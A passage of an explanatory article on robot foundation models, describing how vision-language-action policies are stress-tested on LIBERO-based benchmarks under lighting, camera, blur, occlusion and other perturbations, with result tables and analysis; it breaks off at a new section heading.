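# Robustness and interpretability of robot foundation models: how they respond to visual and physical changes, and how far they can be inspected

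## What is a robot foundation model, and how is one stress-tested?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motion. Developers train it on recordings from many robots and tasks, then use it as is or adapt it to a particular arm and job. Most of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by further training a vision-language model, which has already learned from many images and texts, to produce robot commands. A smaller group, the world action models, predict how the scene will change and derive actions from that prediction. Roboticists call all of these models policies, a term for any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next.

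A stress test changes something ordinary about the situation, such as the light, the camera angle or the weight of a mug, while the goal stays the same. This change is called a perturbation. The tester then counts how often the policy still succeeds. Most published tests simulate a single arm at a table.

### One turn of the control loop

Researchers run most of these tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. At the start of each cycle, the policy receives two images, one from a camera overlooking the scene and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. It also receives eight numbers of proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body. According to Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation, these cover the position and orientation of the hand and the state of the gripper. The policy also receives a text instruction, which stays the same throughout the attempt.

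The backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside the VLA, converts the pictures and words into vectors and passes them through its layers. The policy uses the result to compute an action chunk, a short sequence of commands predicted at once. Each command has seven numbers. Three shift the hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. A value of 1 means a 5 cm shift or a 0.5 radian rotation, according to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), and the simulator takes 20 commands a second. The arm carries out the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

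Policies differ in how much of a chunk the robot executes before that happens. Hugging Face runs π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, with ten commands per cycle, or half a second of motion. *MiniWAM* (2026), a world action model, predicts sixteen commands and executes the first ten. The original OpenVLA issues one command at a time. Longer chunks require fewer calls to a large, slow network, but the robot cannot react while it works through them. If a cup slips at the second command of ten, the robot still executes the other eight unchanged.

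There are three common ways to turn the backbone's output into the numbers that make up an action. The first uses discrete action tokens. Developers divide the range of each number into bins and give every bin a token, and the model then writes out an action one token at a time, as a language model writes a sentence. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters and uses Llama 2 as its backbone, works this way (*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). The second is direct regression, used by OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA. The network outputs a whole chunk of real numbers in one pass, and training penalises their distance from the demonstrated ones.

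Flow matching starts from random noise ε in the shape of a chunk and moves it in several small steps towards a plausible chunk a. In training, the network receives mixtures (1 − τ)ε + τa, for τ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction a − ε. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so the method can handle demonstrations that solve the same task in several ways. Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T series and Hugging Face's much smaller SmolVLA all use flow matching to generate motion in a separate part of the network, often called the action expert.

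### Imitation, and why small errors grow

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, the system records images and commands, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's command at each moment. LIBERO has 50 such demonstrations per task, according to *LatBot* (2025). Before training, *VLA-OS* (2025) replays each one in the simulator and discards those that fail, a step it attributes to OpenVLA. The dataset that Hugging Face distributes has 1,693 demonstrations for 40 tasks instead of the expected 2,000, presumably because it was filtered in a similar way.

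After filtering, the training data shows people doing the task well. It contains very few examples of what to do when the gripper is three centimetres to the left of the bowl, because the demonstrators seldom put it there. If a policy drifts slightly, the robot therefore reaches a state unlike those in the training data. The policy's next command is then likely to be worse, which moves the robot even further from those states.

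In the worst case, a policy never recovers from its first mistake. If it makes that mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, a mistake at step t spoils every step from t to the end. The expected number of bad steps in an attempt of T steps is then at most the sum of ε(T − t + 1) over all t, or about εT²/2. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the expected number would be only εT. With one mistake per thousand steps and an attempt of 280 steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most about 39 without recovery and 0.28 with immediate recovery.

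Real policies sometimes recover from errors, but they still tend to score lower on longer tasks. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) ran a version of π0.5 on LIBERO, and the policy succeeded in 97 to 99 of 100 attempts on each group of short tasks and in 87 of 100 on the long ones. Length is not the only factor, since scores can also differ widely between two long tasks. *Foresight* (2026) reports that π0-FAST, a variant of π0 with discrete tokens, put the cream cheese and the butter in the basket in all 50 attempts, but put two moka pots on the stove in only one of 50.

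### End-to-end control

Engineers call a VLA end-to-end because one network turns pixels into commands, and training adjusts all of it based on the final output. A conventional robot splits the work among a perception module that estimates where the objects are, a planner that decides the order of actions, a motion planner that computes a path for the joints, and a controller that follows the path.

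*Foresight* used the planning half of this approach to produce demonstrations for a VLA. A symbolic planner broke each task into steps such as pick, place and stack, and a motion planner then computed collision-free joint trajectories for them. If a robot of this kind drops a cube, an engineer can usually find the error by reading the plan, comparing the cube's estimated position with its real one, and checking the path. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee and program every type of step.

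Inside a VLA there are only activations, the numbers that each layer computes. None of them has an agreed meaning, so there is no plan to read and no stated position to compare. The first step is therefore to test the policy from outside by changing its circumstances one at a time.

### LIBERO and its crowded top

Bo Liu and colleagues published LIBERO in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Robustness testers use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. Spatial varies where a bowl stands, Object varies which grocery item goes in the basket, Goal varies the task in a fixed scene, and Long (also called LIBERO-10) chains two or more operations, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. It counts as a success if the simulator detects that the goal has been met within a set number of steps. An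 attempt that runs out of time is a failure, according to *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026).

Models have little room left to improve on the unperturbed tasks. Physical Intelligence reports an average of 96.85% for π0.5, and Hugging Face got 97.5% when it reproduced the result. *MINERVA* (2026) describes a policy with only 0.54 million parameters that reaches 95.05%, within 2.4 points of a model 7,700 times its size. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, built a small network with no language encoder that scored at or near the best published results. They also report that most of the claimed gains on LIBERO are not provably statistically significant. The clean success rate, meaning the share of successes without any perturbation, is weak evidence of general skill if a network that cannot read the instruction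 does as well as the leading models.

### LIBERO-MOR

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a stress test on these 40 tasks, and its design is a good example of how such tests work. It sorts perturbations by where they enter the control loop.

| Entry point | Perturbations | One example, mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Vision (10) | Blur from motion or from poor focus, random pixel noise, JPEG compression, brighter or darker light, shadows, splashes of liquid over the picture, a partly covered view, a shaking camera, a displaced camera | A mask over 10, 20 or 40% of the image |
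| Language (4) | Paraphrase, ambiguous instruction, distractor instruction, typos | One, two or three extra clauses beside the real instruction |
| Proprioception (3) | Joint noise, hand-pose noise, missing readings | Hand-position noise of 1, 3 or 5 cm (standard deviation) |
| Action (3) | Execution noise, delay, dropped commands | Commands arrive 1, 3 or 5 steps late |
| Environment (2) | Object dynamics (mass and friction), distractor objects | One, three or five extra objects on the table |

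Each perturbed rollout has exactly one perturbation at one of three severities and is paired with a clean rollout that has the same task, random seed and starting state. The goal and the success check never change. With 40 tasks, 22 perturbations, three severities and five seeds, each policy runs 13,200 perturbed rollouts. It also runs 200 clean rollouts, which serve as the reference for all 66 combinations of perturbation and severity. The total for seven policies is 93,800 rollouts.

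The change in success rate is the perturbed rate minus the clean rate, in percentage points. Relative robustness (RR) is the perturbed rate divided by the clean rate. For π0.5, the clean rate is 97.00% and the perturbed rate is 62.68%, so the change is 62.68 − 97.00 = −34.32 points and RR is 62.68 / 97.00 = 64.62%. RR can be higher than the share of clean successes that survive perturbation, because it also counts rollouts that failed when clean but succeeded when perturbed.

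An RR of 100% is also not always achievable. The strongest setting of the ambiguous instruction deletes each attribute and each spatial relation with probability 0.92, but success still requires the original object in the original place, so even a policy that understood language perfectly would have to guess.

| Policy | How it generates actions | Clean (%) | Perturbed (%) | Change (points) | RR (%) |
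|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 97.00 | 62.68 | −34.32 | 64.62 |
| TBD-VLA | Diffusion over discrete tokens, block by block | 95.50 | 59.50 | −36.00 | 62.30 |
| CogACT | Diffusion | 94.00 | 58.33 | −35.67 | 62.06 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Flow matching | 95.00 | 57.38 | −37.62 | 60.40 |
| AVA-VLA | Continuous prediction with attention to task history | 95.00 | 49.67 | −45.33 | 52.29 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Direct regression | 92.50 | 48.64 | −43.86 | 52.58 |
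| UniVLA | Decoding of learned latent actions | 79.00 | 39.68 | −39.32 | 50.23 |

(Diffusion, like flow matching, refines noise into an action over several steps.)

Chen and colleagues stress that the policies rank differently in the perturbed runs than in the clean ones, but the order changes only in the middle of the table. π0.5 and TBD-VLA take the top two places in both rankings, and OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA take the bottom two. CogACT rises from fifth place to third, and AVA-VLA falls from a tie for third to fifth. The clean order in the middle meant little because the scores were so close. Out of 200 rollouts, TBD-VLA succeeded in 191, GR00T and AVA-VLA in 190 each, and CogACT in 188.

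GR00T and AVA-VLA perform equally well on clean tasks, but perturbations separate them by 7.71 points. More than a third of that gap comes from the distractor instruction alone, under which AVA-VLA almost never succeeds, while GR00T still succeeds about 63% of the time.

The overall score also depends on the mix of perturbations. Ten of the 22 are visual and two concern the environment, so visual changes count five times as much as environmental ones. Averaging the five entry points equally raises π0.5's score to about 66%, but the seven policies stay in the same order as in the table, with AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT practically tied.

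### The step limit and the absolute levels

Some of the losses at LIBERO-MOR's mildest settings look too large for their causes. π0.5's success rate drops from 97% to 74.5% under JPEG compression at quality 90, to 74.0% under a change of 0.1 in light intensity, and to 76.0% under noise of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) on the joint readings. Stronger compression lowers it further, to 59.5%, but stronger joint noise lowers it only to 72.5%. As the change in light grows from 0.1 to 0.75, the success rate goes from 74.0% to 75.0% to 74.5%. Each figure comes from 200 rollouts and has a standard error of about three points, so these differences are within sampling error. Since a larger change in light does no further harm, the light probably did not cause the initial drop.

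The other policies also drop at first and then level off, whether the perturbation affects the image, the wording, the joint readings or the commands. Distractor objects, the mildest perturbation on average, still give a mean RR of only 77.96% across the seven policies. Chen and colleagues note one such flat curve, for TBD-VLA under motion blur, and distinguish the initial loss from the response to stronger blur, but they do not explain what causes the initial loss.

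*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier stress test on the same tasks, found much smaller losses. It varied the intensity, direction and colour of the light and the pattern of shadows, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. In LIBERO-MOR, which uses a checkpoint whose name lists the same four suites, OpenVLA-OFT falls from 92.5% to an average of about 67% under brightness changes and 66% under shadow. Some difference is natural because the two teams did not apply identical changes, but that may not explain the whole gap between a loss of six points and one of about 26.

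One possible cause is the step limit. Chen and colleagues state that all models share a cap of 220 steps per episode, or eleven seconds of robot time. Testers normally set a separate limit for each suite. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* lists the usual limits, and a copy of Physical Intelligence's evaluation script, kept by the Hugging Face user uryzhpi, notes the length of the longest training demonstration next to each limit.

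| Suite | Longest demonstration (steps) | Usual limit | LIBERO-MOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 193 | 220 | 220 |
| Object | 254 | 280 | 220 |
| Goal | 270 | 300 | 220 |
| Long | 505 | 520 | 220 |

The *LIBERO Evaluation* guide for RLinf, a robot-training framework, uses the length of the longest demonstration as the minimum step limit, and some testers set higher limits. *ELMO* (2026) allows 280 steps on Spatial, and *MiniWAM* allows 700 on the long suite. The figure of 220 is the normal limit for Spatial. Somebody may have carried it over to the other three suites as a default, but this is a guess.

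A cap of 220 steps should make most tasks in the long suite fail. In *Foresight*'s records of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, nine of the ten long tasks take more than 220 steps on average. Even the cream cheese and butter task, which π0-FAST never failed, took 265. Only putting the book in the caddy takes fewer, at 193 and 183 steps for the two models. If the other nine could not be completed within the cap, a flawless policy would complete at most 31 of 40 tasks, or 77.5%. Excluding settings with distractor objects, π0.5 scores no higher than 76.5% in the remaining 63 settings of LIBERO-MOR.

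The clean results do not fit a 220-step cap, however. π0.5 succeeded in 97.00% of its 200 clean rollouts, so it failed only six and must have completed at least 44 of the 50 on the long suite. That is a success rate of at least 88%, about what the π0.5 tested in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* achieved with 600 steps. π0.5 learns its pace from the same demonstrations as the other models, so it is hard to see how it could finish these tasks within 220 steps. The simplest explanation is that the clean rollouts were allowed more steps than the perturbed ones. In that case, π0.5 would have an RR of about 80% even under a perturbation that had no effect.

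That reading is also hard to reconcile with the results for distractor objects. π0.5 succeeds in 75.5% of rollouts with one extra object on the table, 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five. The last figure requires at least 36 successes on the long suite, which a cap on all perturbed runs would rule out. The success rates of TBD-VLA and GR00T also rise, to 88.0% and 81.5%. More clutter should not make a task easier, so something besides the clutter seems to change in those runs.

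The appendices do not show whether the step limit causes the plateau. Some perturbed results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 carry the fingerprint of an older version of the test specification. Chen and colleagues checked that these rollouts are valid and match the current list, and they report that the step limit did not change between versions. The other five policies also show the plateau, so the older version can hardly explain it fully. The printed tables break the results down by entry point, perturbation and severity, but not by suite. Chen and colleagues plan to release a breakdown by suite with their data, which would settle the question. If the step limit is the cause, policies should almost never succeed on the long tasks, even under the weakest perturbation, while their success rate on the Spatial suite should barely fall.

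Until then, the cause remains unexplained, and the rankings are more reliable than the absolute scores. The rankings are still uncertain because a time limit hurts a slow policy more than a fast one. The 3.18-point gap between π0.5 and TBD-VLA could reflect speed as much as robustness. The gap between GR00T and AVA-VLA is harder to attribute to speed, since much of it can be traced to particular perturbations. The safest comparisons are between perturbed runs of the same policy. For example, a step limit cannot explain why π0.5 falls from 65.0% under mild motion blur to 0.5% under strong blur.

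## How do policies respond to changes in lighting, camera view and image quality?

In simulation, the best current policies perform almost as well when the lighting changes. Their performance still drops considerably when the camera moves or the arm starts in an unfamiliar position, and they usually fail if one of their two cameras stops working. Policies were much weaker when LIBERO-Plus appeared in October 2025, and some of the models it tested could hardly complete a task under different lighting.

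### The design of LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues published in 2026 at the computer vision conference CVPR, changes the 40 LIBERO tasks in seven ways. Two of these are rearranging objects and rewording instructions. Fei and colleagues define the other five as follows.

| Change | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position around the scene and direction of the third-person camera | 1.01 to 2 times the distance, 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, 2 to 10 degrees of turn |
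| Start position | The arm's joint angles at the start | A change of 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows on or off | Set separately for each scene |
| Background | Texture of the walls, table or floor | 950 textures |
| Noise | Motion blur, out-of-focus blur, zoom blur, fog, distortion as through textured glass | Five strengths each |

The camera change affects only the camera overlooking the scene, not the one on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues call their perturbations modest, which describes the smallest camera changes better than the largest. Doubling the camera's distance halves the apparent size of every object, and a 75-degree swing shows the table from another side. A single camera score averages the results for small and large changes.

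The team first generated 14,000 variants, 500 for each combination of suite and type of change. They then dropped the variants that all or most of their trial models solved, which left 10,030. Their first comparison of models predates this filtering, while later papers use the filtered set, so the same model has slightly different scores in the two tables below. For example, π0 scores 15.8% with a moved camera on the unfiltered set and 13.8% on the filtered set.

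### Ten checkpoints from 2024 and 2025

Fei and colleagues tested ten checkpoints, meaning saved versions of trained models. Five of them show most of the range (success in %):

| Policy | Clean | Camera | Start position | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
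| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |

The ten checkpoints had an average success rate of 28.5% with a moved camera, 30.5% from a changed start position, 50.8% under noise, 61.0% in different light and 67.5% against a new background. UniVLA had the highest success rate from a changed start position, at 50.3%.

π0 has a particularly uneven profile. It succeeds in nearly 80% of runs under changed light, background or noise, yet it fails almost every time the arm starts elsewhere. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST. That can hardly be the whole story, since the two are closely related and yet 50 points apart under camera changes.

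How well a policy handles a moved camera also depends on the task. On the filtered set, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 88.3% of the moved-camera variants in the Spatial suite, but in only 38.7% of those in the long suite.

### Why a moved camera does more harm than a lamp

Changing the lighting alters the colours in the image but not where objects appear in it, whereas moving the camera changes where everything appears. The policy does not receive the camera's position as an input. During training it learned which arm movements go with which places in the image, and the overhead camera was in the same position in all the LIBERO demonstrations.

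If a camera one metre from a bowl turns by 5 degrees, the bowl shifts in the image about as far as if it had moved 9 cm across the view (1 m × tan 5° ≈ 0.087 m). The gripper shifts too, so a policy that steers by the distance between gripper and bowl could still reach the bowl. A policy that relies on the bowl's position in the image would reach several centimetres to the side.

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) test w²VLA, a policy that receives a map of where the target object is in the image. In the LIBERO-Plus test they took this map directly from the simulator, so it was correct even after the camera had moved. Success fell from 88.6% to 88.1% under noise, 87.0% in different light and 9.8% with a moved camera. Failure to recognise the object cannot explain the drop with a moved camera. Tsagkas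 and colleagues conclude that the learned link between a place in the image and a movement of the hand holds only for the camera view used in training.

Changing the arm's start position causes a different problem. The arm begins in the kind of unfamiliar state that a policy otherwise reaches only after a series of small errors.

### The wrist camera and the blackout test

When the lighting changed, OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 4.4%, while OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera, since OpenVLA uses only the third-person view. The wrist camera is close enough to the object that its shape and its contact with the gripper stay visible under most lighting.

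OpenVLA-OFT coped better with changes in lighting and camera view than a version trained without the wrist camera image. Under different lighting, the normal version lost 11.3 points and the version without the wrist image lost 27.1. When the third-person camera was moved, they lost 37.4 and 78.5 points. The wrist image made no difference when the background changed. When the robot's start position changed, the version without the wrist image did better, scoring 43.7% against 37.2%. One plausible reason is that a different arm pose also moves the wrist camera, so both images become unfamiliar at once.

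The lack of a wrist camera explains only part of OpenVLA's drop in performance. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera has the same single view and backbone as OpenVLA, but it lost 27.1 points when the lighting changed, while OpenVLA lost 72.1. The two models also differ in how they generate actions and in how their developers fine-tuned them, and Fei and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

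Another, more drastic test replaced the third-person image with a black frame throughout the run and left the wrist image intact. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. When both images were black, success fell to nearly zero. The policies therefore need visual input, but for many tasks the wrist camera's view is enough. It helps that the objects in LIBERO are always in roughly the same places, so an arm following its usual path brings the target into that camera's view.

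*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which tests policies with missing, late or contradictory camera images, applied the same idea to newer models. It removed one view at a time, either leaving it out or replacing it with a constant image or a copy of the other view. The table gives success in %, averaged over these removal methods. The last three models are world action models.

| Policy | Both views | Wrist view only | Third-person view only |
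|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 43.2 | 15.3 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 48.8 | 7.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 43.3 | 2.2 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 19.7 | 0.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 40.6 | 1.4 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 0.9 | 35.0 |

Five of the six policies depend more on the wrist camera, while LaWAM depends more on the other camera. With only its wrist view, π0.5, the strongest VLA here on clean tasks, does no better than OpenVLA-OFT, and it fails almost completely without that view.

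OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 15.3% of runs when it loses the wrist image at test time, but the version that Fei and colleagues trained without that image succeeds in 95.3%. The third-person view therefore contains enough information for nearly all the tasks, so missing information is not the main cause of these failures. A policy trained with both views apparently learns to depend on both.

An outdated camera image can hurt a policy's performance more than a missing one, perhaps because it shows the arm in an old position. *LIBERO-VPro* also delayed, froze or replayed the images from one camera while the other stayed live. With an outdated third-person view, π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of runs, about half its rate with that view missing. The other two VLAs also did worse with the outdated view than without it, while the three world action models did somewhat better. The comparison is rough because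 the averages cover delays of several lengths.

*LIBERO-VPro* reports even larger drops in success on a real Franka arm when the third-person camera image is black. π0.5 fell from ten successes in ten trials to none on a pick-and-place task, and from ten to one on a box-moving task. LaWAM fell from eight to none on both tasks. A fall from ten to zero is too large to be chance, even with only ten trials.

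### Occlusion and blur

Occlusion, an irregular mask over part of the image, is the most damaging of LIBERO-MOR's ten visual changes. Chen and colleagues report that all seven of their policies did badly under it, with relative robustness ranging from 22.78% to 44.16% and averaging 32.70%.

Success depends heavily on what the mask hides. In its own masking test, *LIBERO-VPro* hid either the target object or the area around the gripper. With the object hidden, to varying degrees and at various stages of the task, the six policies still succeeded in 81% to 93% of runs. When the mask covered the gripper, or the place where it touches the object or sets it down, success ranged from 72% for π0 to 16% for OpenVLA-OFT, and masking the gripper itself did the most harm. A policy can often reach a hidden object by repeating a learned motion, but it needs a view of the gripper to make the final corrections.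 LIBERO-MOR places its masks at random, so a large one may well cover the gripper.

Policies differ much more in their robustness to blur than to occlusion. Under motion blur, which smears the image in one direction, relative robustness averages 45.93% but ranges from 2.32% for UniVLA to 68.59%. Under blur from poor focus, it ranges from 23.42% to 67.71%. UniVLA's weakness is quite specific, since its relative robustness is between 57.6% and 64.8% under random pixel noise, brightness changes and a shaking camera.

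The contrast is clearest in the curves for increasing motion blur. The table gives relative robustness as a percentage and blur as the length of the smear in pixels.

| Policy | Mild (5 pixels) | Medium (9) | Strong (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| π0.5 | 67.0 | 35.6 | 0.5 |
| TBD-VLA | about 68 | about 68 | about 68 |

CogACT and GR00T N1.7 also decline, but less steeply than the first two. The mild column probably includes the unexplained loss that affects most of LIBERO-MOR's perturbed runs, so the change from left to right is more informative than the values themselves. TBD-VLA shows no such change. π0.5 has the best overall score of the seven policies but the worst result in this table. Averaged over the three strengths, it keeps 76.8% of its clean success rate under both brightness changes and shadow, but only 34.4% under motion blur.

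Nobody has yet explained the difference. Chen and colleagues test whole systems, each with its own image preprocessing, and blur could affect any step from image resizing to the action expert. LIBERO-Plus doesn't help locate the cause, because its noise score combines motion blur with four other distortions, so OpenVLA-OFT's 76.7% under noise could include a very low score on one of the five.

### Do separate changes add up?

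LIBERO-MOR and most of LIBERO-Plus change one thing at a time, but in a workshop the camera position and the lighting may both change. Fei and colleagues define a compositionality gap to find out whether the results for single changes predict the result for two changes together.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate without any change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under the first and the second change alone, and s₁₁ the rate under both. Let S be the sum of the four. If each condition gets the same number of runs, a fraction s₁₁/S of all successful runs had both changes. A fraction (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S had the first change, with or without the second, and (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S had the second. The gap is the covariance of the two changes among the successful runs:

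gap = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

This simplifies to (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S². The gap is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, meaning each change cuts success by the same factor whether or not the other is present. A negative gap means the two changes together cut success by more than the product of their separate factors.

Suppose a policy has a success rate of 0.95 in clean runs and 0.60 under either change alone. If the changes act independently, its success rate under both should be 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.38, which gives a gap of about 0. If the joint rate is only 0.20, S is 2.35 and the gap is (0.95 × 0.20 − 0.36) / 2.35² ≈ −0.03. This gap looks small because of the division by S², but it corresponds to a joint success rate 18 percentage points lower than independence predicts.

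The measure uses factors because losses in percentage points cannot simply be added. In the experiment, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by about 40 points with a moved camera and about 58 with a changed start position. Those losses add up to more than its success rate with no changes, but it still succeeded in 19.05% of runs with both changes.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six types of change (everything except the instruction), with 2,000 runs per pair. The gap was negative for every pair. The clearest case combined a new background with a moved camera. The policy succeeded in 97.1% of runs with no changes, 85.75% with only the new background and 57.30% with only the moved camera. If the effects of the two changes were independent, it would succeed in 50.6% of runs with both, but it succeeded in 37.70%. The gap for this pair was −0.016. Across the 15 pairs, joint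 success was between 3 and 13 percentage points below the independent prediction, with an average shortfall of between 6 and 7 points.

Twelve of the 15 gaps are statistically significant at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The other three combine a change in light with a change in object layout, background or start position. Because there are 15 tests, a stricter threshold is appropriate, and dividing 0.05 by 15 leaves five significant pairs, all of which include a moved camera or image noise. The consistent direction of the gaps is still good evidence of a real effect, though the pairs are not independent, because the result for each single change is used in five comparisons.

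Fei and colleagues interpret the gaps as a sign that the model's internal representations mix up the different kinds of change. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the errors from each change add up. A grasp tolerates an error of perhaps a centimetre or two, and a new background and a moved camera may each cause an error small enough to tolerate but together exceed the limit. The two explanations can't be distinguished from success rates alone. Either way, multiplying the success rates for single changes gives someone deploying a robot too optimistic a forecast for combined changes.

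### Where current models stand

The scores of OpenVLA and π0 are now mostly of historical interest. In the most careful update, *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models through the filtered LIBERO-Plus three times each. They consider only the evaluations of π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM fully faithful to the official procedure. *RoboSeed* (2026) adds results for ABot-M0, another open model. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives the highest score found, which the developers report for their own model.

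None of the models in the table was trained on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. The total score also covers changes to object layout and instructions. For the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, the total is an average of the category scores, weighted by the number of variants in each category.

| Policy | Tested by | Total | Camera | Start position | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
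| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| FastWAM | Wang and colleagues | 69.2 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Wang and colleagues | 74.8 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 84.4 |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 |
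| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 84.4 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 87.1 |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | Its developers | 89.6 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 92.4 |

The figures for π0.5 are the most trustworthy because a second source supports them. Tsagkas and colleagues quote a separate evaluation in which π0.5 succeeded 84.6% of the time overall, 72.0% with a changed camera view and 76.6% with a changed start position. Success from a changed start position rose from 6% with π0, a model from the same company, to about 75% with π0.5. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from pre-training on many viewpoints and robots. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

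Changes in lighting are now hardly a problem in this simulator. Wang and colleagues ran six models, which average 95.42% under changed light, with a lowest score of 93.70%. π0.5 does about as well in altered light (96.76%) as on clean tasks (96.52%). This strengthens the suspicion that something other than the light caused its initial drop in LIBERO-MOR's brightness test.

Camera changes and start positions remain difficult, with averages of 58.26% and 60.35% over the same six models. For start positions, LIBERO-Plus changes only the robot's initial joint angles, although Wang and colleagues and some other recent papers describe this category as a change in the robot's appearance or build. Weak points vary by model. GR00T N1.7 handles a moved camera fairly well but a changed start position badly, while FastWAM shows the opposite pattern. FastWAM also loses about 30 points when the background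 changes, which hardly affects π0.5.

Clean scores do not reveal these weaknesses. The six models score within 1.58 points of each other on the standard tasks, but Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which has the best clean score, falls to 40.22% when the camera is moved. Its evaluation is among those that Wang and colleagues still regard as provisional, but the pattern also holds for the three models with faithful evaluations. Their clean averages span 1.36 points, while their averages over the six types of change other than wording span 14.62 points.

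Other developers have tested their own models, reporting totals of 85.1% for *StellaVLA* (2026), 82.5% for *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and 80.8% for *CIALLO* (2026). MachEmbodied-U0 succeeds in 99.0% of clean runs but in only 70.2% with a moved camera. StellaVLA made its largest gain, 23.5 points, on camera changes. It had little room to improve on light and background, where its comparison model was already close to the maximum. Developers choose which checkpoint to report, so these totals deserve less weight than those from independent tests.

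New models do not always score higher on LIBERO-Plus. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% for its model, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT, but the two models succeed on different variants. LIBERO-Plus sorts its variants into five levels of difficulty by how many of four older models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved them, rather than by the size of the change. All four solved the variants in level 1 and none solved those in level 5. Leap-VLA succeeds in 53.3% of the level 5 variants but fails in about a fifth of the level 1 variants.

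## Do policies follow the object and the instruction, or a remembered position?

Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO rely heavily on where objects were in the demonstrations, and they usually fail when an object is far outside that area. Their use of the instruction varies more. Some policies carry out the same task regardless of the instruction when the scene alone reveals the task, but depend on the instruction when several tasks share a scene. Two papers from October 2025 concluded that such models hardly use language at all, but experiments from 2026 support only a narrower claim.

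### Extra objects and displaced targets

Some LIBERO-Plus variants add objects to the table from a set of 416 distractors. Others move or turn the target but keep the relation that identifies it, so the bowl next to the cookie box stays next to it. Fei and colleagues report that extra objects barely reduce the performance of five of their ten checkpoints, including π0 and UniVLA, while displaced targets reduce the models' performance a lot. They conclude that the policies have learned positions and not what the objects are.

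However, displacing the target does not always cause failure. Across both kinds of rearrangement, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 77.1% of runs, π0 in 70.4% and UniVLA in 34.3%. Since distractors hardly affect UniVLA, displaced targets must make up a good part of the variants. OpenVLA-OFT must still reach many of them, which it could not do by always returning to exactly the same spot. The policy may go to a remembered area and use vision to correct the last few centimetres, as the masking results in *LIBERO-VPro* also suggest.

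### LIBERO-PRO

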